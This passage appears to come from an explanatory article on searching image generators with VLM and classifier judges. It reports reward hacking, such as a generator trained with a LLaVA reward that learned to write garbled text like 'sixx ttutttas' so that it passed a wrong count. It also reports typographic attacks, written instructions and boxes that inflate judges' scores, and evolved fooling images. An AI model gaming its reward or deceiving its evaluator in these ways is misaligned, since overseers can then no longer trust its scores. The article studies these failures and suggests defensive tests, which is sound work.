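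The researchers tried up to 256 starting noises per picture and kept the one with the highest score. As the search grew, the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, kept improving. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of real photographs, improved at first and then got worse. The two scores diverged because the quality of individual pictures rose (higher precision) while the set covered less of the variety in real photographs (lower recall).

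The classifiers scored one picture at a time, so the search didn't reward variety, and the noises it selected clustered where the classifiers were most confident. When Ma and colleagues selected pictures using FID, FID improved substantially, but this method requires knowing in advance which metric the final test will use.

This loss may not matter to someone who needs one picture of six turtles, because a typical picture can still be correct. It matters more to someone building a training set or illustrating a book. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about false yeses, since turtle pictures with little variety can still all show turtles.

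### The case for local search

Ma and colleagues partly blamed best-of-N, because it draws from the whole space of starting noises and so quickly reaches the region the classifier scores highest. They proposed two methods that stay closer to where they start, the zero-order search described earlier and search over paths. Search over paths removes part of the noise from several candidates, adds fresh noise to create variants, and partly denoises them again. The verifier scores a rough preview of each variant, and the search continues from the best ones.

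Both methods reduced how much FID worsened while still raising the Inception Score. Zero-order search needed small steps to do this. With a large step size, it reached the highest Inception Score of the three sizes tested, but FID began to worsen after about 1,000 runs of the generator's network.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, warn that a local search can get stuck at a nearby peak or leave the range of realistic pictures. Their local search follows the verifier's gradient. Because simple gradient updates can produce adversarial samples, they alternate the gradient steps with steps that add noise and remove it again, which pulls the sample back towards pictures the generator would normally make. Local search therefore isn't automatically safe. When Ma and colleagues make small changes to the noise, the generator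 still produces every picture as usual, whereas a gradient can push a half-finished picture into a state the generator would never produce by itself.

Zhang and colleagues also use a global method that goes back to a noisier stage whenever the verifier's score falls below a threshold. This method uses more computation on hard requests and less on easy ones. With a fallible yes/no judge, however, it also concentrates the search on requests for which most yeses are likely to be false.

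### Results on text prompts

Ma and colleagues then moved from class labels to text and searched with the generator FLUX.1-dev on the 200 prompts of DrawBench. They used three verifiers. An aesthetic predictor rated visual appeal without seeing the prompt, CLIPScore measured the similarity between the picture and the text, and ImageReward predicted human preferences. A fourth option, the ensemble, ranked the candidates by each verifier and averaged the ranks. The VLM Gemini 1.5 Flash, which took no part in the search, graded the winners from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt. The results for best-of-96 were as follows:

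| Verifier in the search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching for beauty made the images match the text slightly less well, and searching for a high CLIPScore made them slightly less beautiful. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking too, but it was mild, and Gemini's grade rose in every search. They explain that selection doesn't change the generator, so it could have produced each selected image without the search. No people rated the selected images, so an error that Gemini shares with the verifiers would not show up in the table.

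The harm was clearer on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether a picture matches details of the prompt. Selecting by aesthetic score lowered the result for textures from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.736. ImageReward also beat the ensemble in all six categories, probably because a third of the ensemble's weight went to a predictor that ignores the prompt.

These results weaken the case for local search. On DrawBench, best-of-N got a higher Gemini grade than either local method, whichever verifier guided the search. With the ensemble, the grades were 88.18 for best-of-N, 87.25 for zero-order search and 86.84 for search over paths. The local methods didn't noticeably protect the other scores either. When the aesthetic predictor guided the search, CLIPScore ended at 0.69 or 0.70 under all three methods. Local search preserved variety on ImageNet, but at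 this budget it had little benefit for someone who wants one picture that fits a text prompt.

### Autoregressive generators and a binary VLM judge

An autoregressive generator builds an image from a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model builds a text. A search can therefore keep a promising beginning and try several continuations. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) applies this kind of search to Infinity-2B, which generates an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine.

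They first drew 500 pictures for each DrawBench prompt and calculated the expected best score for every budget up to 500. For all three verifiers, the same ones that Ma and colleagues used, the best score grew with the logarithm of the budget:

expected best score ≈ α × log k + β

Here k is the number of pictures, and α and β are constants for each verifier. Going from 10 to 100 pictures adds about as much score as going from 1 to 10. But the chance of finding a rare cheat grows almost in proportion to k until that chance becomes large. The 500th picture is as likely to be a cheat as the fifth, even though it adds very little to the expected score.

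Beam search raises the score more than best-of-N does with the same number of judgments. At each stage it extends several partial pictures in several ways, finishes and scores all of them, and keeps the partial pictures whose finished versions scored highest. With 390 pictures scored by the aesthetic predictor, beam search raised the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 7.75, while best-of-N raised it to 7.19. CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.67 with both methods. Best-of-N had already lowered it to 0.68 with only 54 pictures, so most of the drop came early.

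Riise and colleagues also used a judge much closer to the turtle judge: LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt. It gave binary answers, and ImageReward broke the ties. The following results are for 195 pictures per search on an extended version of T2I-CompBench:

| Search | Spatial relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| ImageReward, best-of-N | 0.27 | 0.61 |
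| ImageReward, beam search | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, best-of-N | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, beam search | 0.36 | 0.67 |

These are real gains on details that generators often get wrong, and they came from using a binary VLM judge to choose among nearly 200 candidates. The assumed rate of one winning cheat in 1,000 may therefore be too pessimistic for ordinary prompts and this generator. But the benchmark's checkers are also vision models, and the average score can rise even if some of the winning images are cheats.

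Riise and colleagues discuss hacking only briefly and did not count cases of it. They saw the least hacking with ImageReward and LLaVA-OneVision on prompts that combine several requirements. They illustrate the problem with the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat". The aesthetic predictor chose an attractive picture with no metallic ring, while the other verifiers chose pictures that followed the prompt but had badly drawn hands.

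More varied candidates can lower some scores. In a further test, raising the generator's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, improved the counting score with ImageReward from 0.62 to 0.64 but lowered the spatial relations score from 0.30 to 0.29. Riise and colleagues suggest that ImageReward can reject a wrong count more reliably than a wrong layout, so more varied layouts gave it more chances to make a mistake.

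### Choosing among nine pictures

The best evidence from human raters comes from much smaller searches. Li and colleagues collected 1,600 prompts from professional designers for a benchmark called GenAI-Bench. For a random 800 of them, they generated nine pictures with DALL-E 3 and nine with SD-XL, 14,400 in all. Three people rated every picture, so the researchers had human ratings for any picture a search could select.

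Choosing by VQAScore raised the ratings two to three times as much as choosing by PickScore. Choosing by CLIPScore left the ratings unchanged or lowered them. The choice of judge therefore mattered even with only nine candidates.

The gains from VQAScore fit the arithmetic. Among nine candidates, a cheat that occurs once in 1,000 images has less than a 1% chance of appearing, while ordinary failures are common and the judge can often recognise them. Li and colleagues mention Goodhart's law as a concern, but a search this small barely tests it. Their results support choosing among a handful of pictures but provide little evidence about choosing among thousands.

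### Evolution with a VLM choosing the parents

Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures together. Each picture came from a small neural network that computed a colour for every point, and users picked the pictures they liked as parents for the next generation. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the users with VLMs. In each session, a VLM chose parents from 15 pictures per generation for 20 generations, then published one picture to a shared archive, where other sessions could use it as a starting point. Most experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran for 2,000 sessions.

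The VLMs had a general instruction to evolve pictures that resemble familiar objects, but no fixed request and no yes/no question, so the experiment can't measure how often a VLM wrongly answers yes. It does show what accumulates when a VLM breeds the pictures it prefers.

One result was that the archives often contained dozens of minor variations on the same form, and in one setting they filled with nearly identical soda cans seen from above. Replacing a quarter of the VLM's selection steps with random actions made the archives more varied without making the objects less recognisable. More randomness than that made the objects harder to recognise.

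Earle and colleagues also gave the VLMs 1,000 different personalities, such as one searching for "a visual representation of 'jealousy'". Noisy, mostly grey patterns that a person can't interpret made up 10–20% of the resulting archives, but were almost absent from the other experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compare these patterns to adversarial attacks. They suspect that many VLMs with different personalities shaped the same images, each judging that the noise matched its own goal. They haven't tested this, but a judge could accept many different images as matching a vague goal such as "jealousy".

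The automatic measure of variety did not detect the noisy patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned each picture, and the researchers measured how much the captions differed in meaning. The archives with the noisy patterns scored 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730. Gemini had also selected the pictures, so it could interpret the noise as meaningful both when selecting and when captioning. With two smaller Qwen3-VL models as selectors instead, the archives collapsed completely into high-frequency noise.

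*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way for an evolutionary search to go wrong. The search evolved the settings of Lenia, a simulation in which simple rules produce moving, lifelike patterns. CLIP scored how closely the patterns matched a target text, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. The VLM Gemma-3 viewed the result and proposed the next target eight times in each run.

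The targets drifted away from the original request. After "a pepperoni pizza", Gemma-3 generated the target "pulsating bioluminescence". In a run that began with "a flower", it repeated the word "fragment" in the last four targets, and the search settled into a local optimum. In some runs the patterns vanished permanently. More search sometimes helped. Doubling the optimisation steps per target from 2,000 to 4,000 produced a much better caterpillar. Baid and colleagues mainly show that a search should keep the original request fixed, because otherwise it can reach a target that was not requested.

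### Setting the method and the budget

A sensible first step is to generate about 100 pictures without selection and count by hand how many meet the request. If the share of pictures that meet it is p, about 3/p candidates give a 95% chance of at least one that does. With p = 2%, that is 150 candidates, close to the best budget in the turtle table. If none of the 100 pictures meets the request, p is probably below 3% and could be far lower.

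The share of winning cheats, q, matters just as much. With 3/p candidates, the chance that at least one is a cheat is roughly 3q/p when q is much smaller than p. For p = 2% and q = 0.1%, that chance is about 15%. If p is only 0.2%, the search needs 1,500 candidates, and the chance of a cheat rises to 78%. When cheats are as common as true pictures, no number of candidates solves the problem, and a clearer prompt, a better generator or a different judge will help more than a longer search.

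It is hard to measure q in advance. Even 1,000 pictures without a cheat only show that q is probably below 0.3%. A practical alternative is to draw several hundred pictures for each of a few requests, score them all once, and pick the winners of random subsets of 10, 30, 100 and 300. A person then checks whether the winners keep getting better as the subsets grow. This resampling needs no further calls to the judge. Riise and colleagues used the same kind of resampling to calculate expected scores. Several requests are necessary because large subsets overlap. In a pool of 500, for example, the same top picture wins 60% of the subsets of 300.

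For most requests, best-of-N with four to ten candidates is the right place to start, since it has the strongest support from human ratings and can't make any kind of picture more than ten times as likely. If that fails because true pictures are rare, a search through 100 or 200 candidates is reasonable, provided a person looks at the winner. Beam search reaches higher scores for the same number of judgments, so its results warrant at least as much checking. Local search over noise makes sense when the user wants a varied set.

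Evolution and gradient ascent are better kept for requests that the generator can't meet by independent draws. Both can produce pictures outside the generator's normal range, where the limits on best-of-N no longer help. In an evolutionary search, a person should look at some of the parents every generation or two, because at a growth factor of eight, a cheat can go from 6% of the population to 80% in two generations.

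Time or money may limit the search before concerns about reward hacking do. In Riise and colleagues' setup, the generator took 0.8 seconds to draw a picture and LLaVA-OneVision took half a second to judge it, while ImageReward needed only 0.025 seconds. Earle and colleagues estimated the cost of a full run at around $10,000, with about 10,000 published pictures and a VLM that saw the whole history of each session.

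## When the image contains the requested words

Black and colleagues trained the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 by reinforcement learning on prompts of the form "n animals", with the VLM LLaVA as part of the reward. The generator began adding text to its pictures. When the prompt asked for six turtles, one picture showed eight under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA mistook the text for the requested number of turtles, so the picture earned a high reward despite the wrong count. Black and colleagues give examples but don't say how common such pictures were.

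### A reward without a yes or no

Black and colleagues describe one reward for matching pictures to prompts and mention no other for the counting prompts. LLaVA answers a general question about the picture, such as "what is happening in this image?", and a program compares the answer with the prompt. The comparison uses BERTScore, which represents each token of a text as a vector that depends on its context. The recall version looks up the most similar token in the description for every token of the prompt and averages the similarities:

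recall = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(pᵢ, dⱼ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the vectors of the prompt's tokens, and the dⱼ are those of the description's tokens.

Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA describes the picture as "eight turtles in the water". The word "turtles" has a close match, but the best match for "six" is "eight", which is similar only because both are small numbers. If LLaVA writes "six turtles in the water" instead, both words have close matches and the reward goes up. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so "eight turtles under the words six turtles" would probably score well too, even though that description shows that the picture contains the words "six turtles" rather than six turtles.

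Correcting one number word changes the score only slightly, but the training compares each reward with others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, so even a small advantage makes a difference.

This is probably why garbled text was enough. Nothing in the reward checks spelling. The lettering only had to make LLaVA more likely to output "six", and few other answers are plausible when "sixx ttutttas" appears above a group of turtles. Training could also have produced the lettering gradually, because marks that looked only slightly like "six" would already have raised the reward for some pictures.

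A yes/no judge may be easier to mislead this way than LLaVA was, because a yes/no question already contains the words that the judge can find in the picture. LLaVA was asked a general question that didn't mention six turtles, so it had to produce the number itself.

### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

Researchers knew about this weakness before the turtle example. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a study of CLIP, Goh and colleagues described typographic attacks and found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name.

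CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector. Training on pairs of images and captions from the web moves each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. To match a photograph of a turtle to its caption, the image encoder has to recognise the animal, but it can match a book cover to a caption that repeats the title by recognising the letters. As a result, a photograph of a turtle and an image of the printed word "turtle" both get vectors near the text vector for "turtle".

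Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions allow this shortcut. They ran a text-recognition model on the nearly two billion images of LAION-2B, a widely used training collection, and compared the words it found with the captions. About 54.6% of the images contained text, and about 61% of those included at least one caption word with exactly the same spelling. Over the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when the comparison allowed small spelling differences.

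Lin, He and colleagues then painted over the text and compared the CLIP scores before and after. Images with text scored 0.336 on average, compared with 0.322 for images without it. Removing the text lowered the score to 0.297. Painting over areas whose shapes were taken from other images lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words and not from damage to the picture. But some images scored higher without their text, such as one of a bag with the name "EMILY" on it, a name that has little to do with what the picture shows.

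To find out whether the captions cause the habit, they trained new CLIP models on different samples of three million LAION images. They tested each model on ImageNet, where it had to recognise objects in photographs. One of the two architectures gave these results:

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% |
| No text in the image | 22.8% |
| Text in the image, none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
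| Text in the image, including every word of the caption | 1.2% |

Text in the images did little harm as long as the captions described something else. When the captions only repeated the text, the model became good at matching printed words to captions but learned almost nothing about objects. The sample size and training method were the same in both cases, which is strong evidence that the repetition caused the difference.

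The bias also spreads from one model to the next. LAION's makers scored image-caption pairs with OpenAI's CLIP and threw out those below 0.28. Pairs whose image shows words from the caption score higher, so they were more likely to stay in, and later models learned from them. When Lin, He and colleagues tested models on single words printed on a blank background, the CLIP trained on LAION-2B gave an average similarity of 0.368 between the printed word and the same word as text, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's original.

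Training on images without text can produce a model with much less of this bias. Lin, He and colleagues removed every image with detected text, kept about 107 million of the best remaining image-caption pairs, and trained a CLIP model whose similarity for printed words was only 0.163. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which had learned from about four times as many pairs. A judge built on such an encoder might also be worse at checking signs and labels. When the same group trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, on images without text, its accuracy on questions that require reading fell from 15.4% to 13.7%. Training it only on images with text raised that accuracy to 19.1%.

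### Handwritten notes beside ordinary objects

Many VLMs have an encoder of this kind. For example, all the LLaVA models in *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) use the same image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. But a judge does more than compare two vectors, so its language model might correct the encoder's mistakes.

SCAM tests this with 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of objects. Next to each object is a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. A second version of each photograph has the writing covered in the colour of the note, and a third has the word added back digitally. The VLM has to say what the picture shows by choosing between the object and the written word, which are given in random order.

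| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA, alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
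| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The encoder alone chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. LLaVA with 34 billion parameters uses the same encoder but was wrong only 15% of the time, so the encoder's output must still contain enough information to identify the object. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can make up for a weak encoder.

Size is only part of the explanation, so a user can't safely assume that a large judge is robust. LLaVA 13B was no better than 7B, and Gemma 12B was worse than 4B. The large Llama model did worse than the much smaller LLaVA 34B. The LLaVA models also use language models from different families, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

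Replacing the encoder did not help either. In the 2025 version of *SCAM*, the researchers trained a small LLaVA model with an encoder that loses only about 25 points to the handwritten notes when tested alone, compared with 65 for the usual one. The new model scored 45.5% on the photographs with notes and 89.7% on those with the notes covered, while the original scored 54.7% and 97.2%. The researchers tried only one small language model and didn't tune the training, so a more careful replacement might still work. They also mention earlier work in which a different encoder, trained to resist attacks, made LLaVA more robust.

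It is also unclear whether better reading makes a judge safer. Larger LLaVA models read text better and also resisted the notes better, but Westerhoff and colleagues cite a study by Kimura and colleagues in which models that read better were more susceptible. A judge has to recognise the words and also treat them as writing, and reading tests measure only whether it recognises them.

The digitally added words misled the VLMs about as often as the handwritten ones, in an average of 26% of the photographs compared with 28%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a physical note, and text drawn by an image generator could mislead VLMs too.

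In one respect, an attack is harder in SCAM than it would be in an image search. The note has to make the model identify a clock as a taxi, although the clock is in plain view. In the turtle picture, the animals were already the right kind, and the writing only had to make the model miscount them.

### The request written across a failed picture

*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs as judges. Its benchmark, FRAME, has 500 pictures, 100 each of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. GPT-4o wrote an instruction from randomly chosen elements, such as three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow. The researchers then changed some elements, for example to four flamingos in a rainforest, and had DALL-E 3 draw the changed version, so that the picture missed the original instruction by a roughly controlled amount. People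 rated the match from 1 to 5, with an average of 2.57, so many pictures were partial failures of the kind a search has to reject.

Eight judges scored each picture from 0 to 5 for quality, coherence and relevance to the instruction. They then scored it again after one of eight changes, none of which made it fit the instruction any better:

- the whole instruction written on the picture
- one keyword from it, such as "Cat"
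- the phrase "Reference Image"
- boxes drawn around the main objects
- higher or lower brightness
- gamma correction, which mostly changes the middle tones
- a black border
- a beauty filter, for pictures of people only

Writing the instruction on the picture raised the average score for every judge in all five groups. The indoor scenes, which people rated 2.48 on average, show how much the judges differed:

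| Judge | Original | Instruction written on it | Boxes around objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.69 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 2.30 | 1.42 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.19 | 3.73 | 3.35 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.51 | 4.73 | 4.33 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B was the easiest to mislead. Its average score for animals rose from 0.83 to 1.74, and its average for indoor scenes also more than doubled. GPT-4.1's averages rose only 4% to 7% across the five groups, or about a tenth of a point. LLaVA-OneVision had already given the unaltered indoor scenes 4.51 out of 5, which left little room for an increase, so its small gain is not evidence of robustness.

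GPT-4o resisted the notes in SCAM better than any other VLM tested, yet the written instruction raised its indoor score by half a point. This may be because in SCAM it had to name a clearly visible object, while here it had to decide how well a crowded room matched a long instruction, and the text gave the answer. A judge's score on one test for typographic attacks is therefore a poor predictor of its score on the other.

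Boxes sometimes raised the average more than text did. They raised GPT-4o's average from 0.67 to 1.19 for animals and from 1.14 to 2.05 for indoor scenes. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a box signals that an object is present, even if its shape, number or position is wrong. Boxes also raised the average for animals by 41% with GPT-4o mini and by 18% with GPT-4.1. They raised some averages slightly and lowered others with GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and lowered every average with LLaVA-OneVision.

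The phrase "Reference Image" serves as a comparison because it adds text without the request. It slightly lowered GPT-4o's average in all five groups, so the content of the instruction raised GPT-4o's scores, not the presence of text. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, almost any text raised the score somewhat. The phrase raised the indoor score by 37%, and the instruction raised it by 108%.

The single keywords and the changes to brightness, tone and borders usually had smaller effects, though a black border raised GPT-4.1 mini's indoor score by 17%. The beauty filter changed scores by between −8% and +4%. Many of these small gains deserve caution because, for each judge and group, Hwang and colleagues tried 16 settings for brightness and gamma, seven border widths and five positions for text, and reported the one that raised the score most. Random variation alone would make the best of 16 settings look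 a little better than the original, which could explain a gain of 1% or 2% but not a doubled score.

Writing the instructions on the images also changed their rankings. Hwang and colleagues generated a second picture for each instruction and asked GPT-4.1 mini which of the two was better, showing each pair in both orders. In four of the five groups, the first set originally won no more often than the second. With the instructions written on it, the first set won more often in all four. Best-of-N depends on this kind of comparison between candidates for the same request.

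Combining two changes raised GPT-4.1 mini's scores somewhat further. For indoor scenes, the best single change raised the average from 1.38 to 1.61, and the best pair, the written instruction and a black border, raised it to 1.69. The written instruction was part of the best pair in four of the five groups.

### Telling the judge about the trick

The cheapest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's prompt. Hwang and colleagues tried two versions with GPT-4.1 mini. One told the judge to disregard superficial changes that don't affect how well the picture matches the instruction, and the other asked it to reason step by step before giving a score. These are the averages without the outdoor scenes:

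| Prompt | Original | Instruction written on it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 | 1.44 | 5.8% |
| With the warning | 1.27 | 1.34 | 5.3% |
| With reasoning first | 1.72 | 1.83 | 6.0% |

Neither the warning nor the reasoning changed the inflation much. The warning lowered the scores of altered and unaltered pictures by about the same amount, which suggests that it made the judge stricter but didn't make it ignore the text. Reasoning reduced the effect of the black border from 10.4% to 7.4%, but it also led boxes to raise scores by 4.1%, when they had slightly lowered them under the standard prompt.

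The warning never mentioned text. Westerhoff and colleagues tested a more specific one by adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, and the VLMs remained about as susceptible as before. A judge may not associate the technical term with a sticky note, so a plain instruction to ignore all writing when counting the animals is still worth trying. It needs a test before anyone relies on it.

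### From added text to a search

People added the text in both of these studies. Nobody ran a search against the judges, and the difference could go either way.

A search could find more effective text than Hwang and colleagues did with two font sizes and five positions. A generator can vary the wording, place the text on a shop sign, a T-shirt or a turtle's shell, and keep whatever scores highest. But the researchers' text was always complete and correctly spelled, and they chose its best position for each judge, so a generator may rarely produce anything comparable.

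Averages also don't show how the gains are distributed, which matters most in a search. GPT-4.1's average for indoor scenes rose by 0.11. Perhaps all 100 pictures gained about 0.11 points, which would rarely change the winner. Or perhaps ten gained 1.1 points and the others gained nothing, which would be a serious problem because best-of-N favors those ten.

The newest judges in these tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from the first half of 2025, so the numbers may not hold for current judges. A user can test a judge directly in less than an hour. The user collects 30 pictures that the judge has correctly rejected and writes the request on each. The user then asks the judge the exact question planned for the search and counts how many answers change to yes. If none change, this kind of writing probably flips fewer than 10% of the judge's correct rejections.

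The test should include a second set of copies with an unrelated phrase of similar length, such as "two bicycles" for the turtles. If both phrases lead the judge to say yes, it is reacting to text in general or to damage to the picture. A third set with misspelled words is worthwhile because the only generator known to have learned to do this from a VLM's descriptions couldn't spell words correctly.

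### Writing that belongs in the picture

Rejecting every picture with text would be simple, but it would discard too much. Lin, He and colleagues found text in more than half of LAION's images, and in 37% of the images in another collection, CC12M. A normal street has shop signs, and a normal kitchen has labelled jars. Slogans and brand logos consist partly or entirely of text. The user therefore has to decide before the search what the writing may count towards:

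| Request | Writing in the picture | What the writing can satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Six turtles | "Six turtles" as a caption | Nothing |
| A street in the rain | Names on shop signs | Nothing, but it belongs in the scene |
| A sign reading "no dogs" | "No dogs" on a sign | The lettering |
| Six turtles in a tank labelled "six turtles" | "Six turtles" on the tank | The label, but not the number of turtles |

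The last request is the hardest for a judge because the picture must contain the words that could mislead it, so text can't be banned. Asking separate questions about the label and the turtles helps because a correct label then can't earn the points for the count. But the judge still sees the label when it counts the turtles, so the count needs a check that doesn't depend on the words, such as covering the label before asking.

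When a prompt requests lettering, the judge or an OCR program can transcribe the sign. Comparing that transcript with the request is a better test than asking whether the sign says "no dogs". An exact comparison would catch "no dogss", which a yes/no judge might accept, just as LLaVA accepted "sixx".

The reverse problem arises when a program looks for forbidden text, for example to subtract points for it. Exact matching would miss the turtle caption. "Sixx" is one letter away from "six", but turning "ttutttas" into "turtles" takes four changes to a seven-letter word. A filter loose enough to catch that will also catch many harmless words.

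### Generators that can spell

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was bad at lettering, so it could cheat only after many rounds of training, when it began to produce something that LLaVA would read as a number. A generator that spells well can write "six turtles" on its first attempt, without that training.

The generator's training data may encourage it to write the requested words in the picture. Captions that repeat the text visible in an image train CLIP to associate the printed words with the caption. A generator trained on the same kind of pairs may learn to turn words in the prompt into letters in the picture. This is a conjecture, because Lin, He and colleagues studied only models that match or describe images.

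With best-of-N, the chance of returning a cheat depends on how often the generator writes the request in the picture without any encouragement. At the earlier assumed rate of one winning cheat in 1,000 pictures, a search through ten candidates returns a cheat 1% of the time. If a generator that spells better writes the request in one picture in 50, the search returns a cheat 18% of the time.

Newer generators may also be better at drawing six turtles, which would make the cheat less likely because the search would have more correct images to choose from. The risk is greatest when generators can easily write the requested words but still struggle to draw what they describe, as with large numbers of objects or the time on Sabour and colleagues' analog clock.

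This problem is clearest in searches over drawing programs. In a graphics language such as SVG, one line of code can put correctly spelled words anywhere in the picture, while drawing six recognisable turtles takes dozens of shapes, so an evolutionary search that starts from simple programs will probably find the text first. If the request needs no lettering, the simplest protection is to remove the text command from the language, although the search can still build letters out of lines.

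## When the image exploits the judge's perception

A drawing program without a text command can still produce stripes, grids and specks of colour, and a judge may accept some of these as well. Three failures of perception are easy to confuse, because in each one the picture contains no writing and the score is still too high:

- A fooling image means nothing to a person, but a model labels it with confidence. Grey static that passes for six turtles would be an example.
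- A small adversarial change leaves an ordinary picture looking the same to a person but flips the answer.
- An overlooked fault is in plain view. The picture shows six turtles, but one of them has two heads, and the score doesn't fall.

Fooling images and small adversarial changes usually require a search with a lot of control over the pixels, but generators already produce faults that the judge overlooks, so those require no such search.

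### Images evolved to fool classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their main target was AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their evolutionary algorithm stored the best image so far for each class. In each round it picked a stored image at random, mutated it and showed it to AlexNet. If the new image scored higher than the stored one for any class, it replaced that image, so an image evolved for the lizard class could become the best one for remote control.

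Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. With free pixels, every pixel had its own three colour values, which started as random noise. With pattern networks like those on Picbreeder, the images tended to have stripes, symmetry and repetition. Picbreeder's users had made recognisable objects with such networks, and the researchers had hoped that evolution guided by AlexNet would do the same.

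After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the pattern images was 88.11%, similar to its confidence in natural photographs, but people could not have named the classes. For images whose pixels evolved independently, median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for the images in 45 classes. On a smaller network that recognizes handwritten digits, both kinds of image reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations.

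Many of the patterns contained features of their class. The "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. If a judge works the same way, a field of repeated shell patterns might score well as a picture of turtles.

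Their main explanation is that a classifier learns only p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. Training constrains this probability near the training photographs, but the region the classifier labels "starfish" extends far beyond them. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount a confident label on an image that would almost never occur. They couldn't test this because the generative models of the time didn't scale to ImageNet pictures.

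Some fooling images also worked on other networks. Two copies of the same ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64% of the images evolved against one of them. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, the figure was about 20%. A second model with a different architecture therefore exposes most images evolved against the first, but it is much less useful once the search also uses its scores. Evolving images against the average confidence of three architectures still produced images scoring at least 90% for 231 classes.

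### Newer classifiers and retraining

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment with two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and added a simpler search. SPOOF starts with a black image, sets one colour channel of one random pixel to a random value, and keeps the change if the confidence rises. These are the median confidences with 50,000 queries per class:

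| Classifier | Pattern networks | Free pixels, evolved | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.2% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.8% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The low result for free pixels in 2014 therefore came from too short a search, not from robustness in AlexNet. SPOOF also changed only 1% to 4% of the pixels, so its images were nearly empty.

Retraining on fooling images has a mixed record. When Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling images" class to ImageNet and retrained, the median confidence that evolved images reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help. Gupta and colleagues had one clear success with a retrained ResNet-50, on which evolved free pixels reached only 2.6%. But SPOOF reached at least 97% on all three retrained classifiers when it was allowed three times the original number of queries.

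### What VLMs do with noise and missing objects

These numbers don't apply directly to a yes/no judge. AlexNet had to divide 100% probability among 1,000 classes, with no "none of these" option, whereas a judge can output "no". The evidence on VLMs is also less direct.

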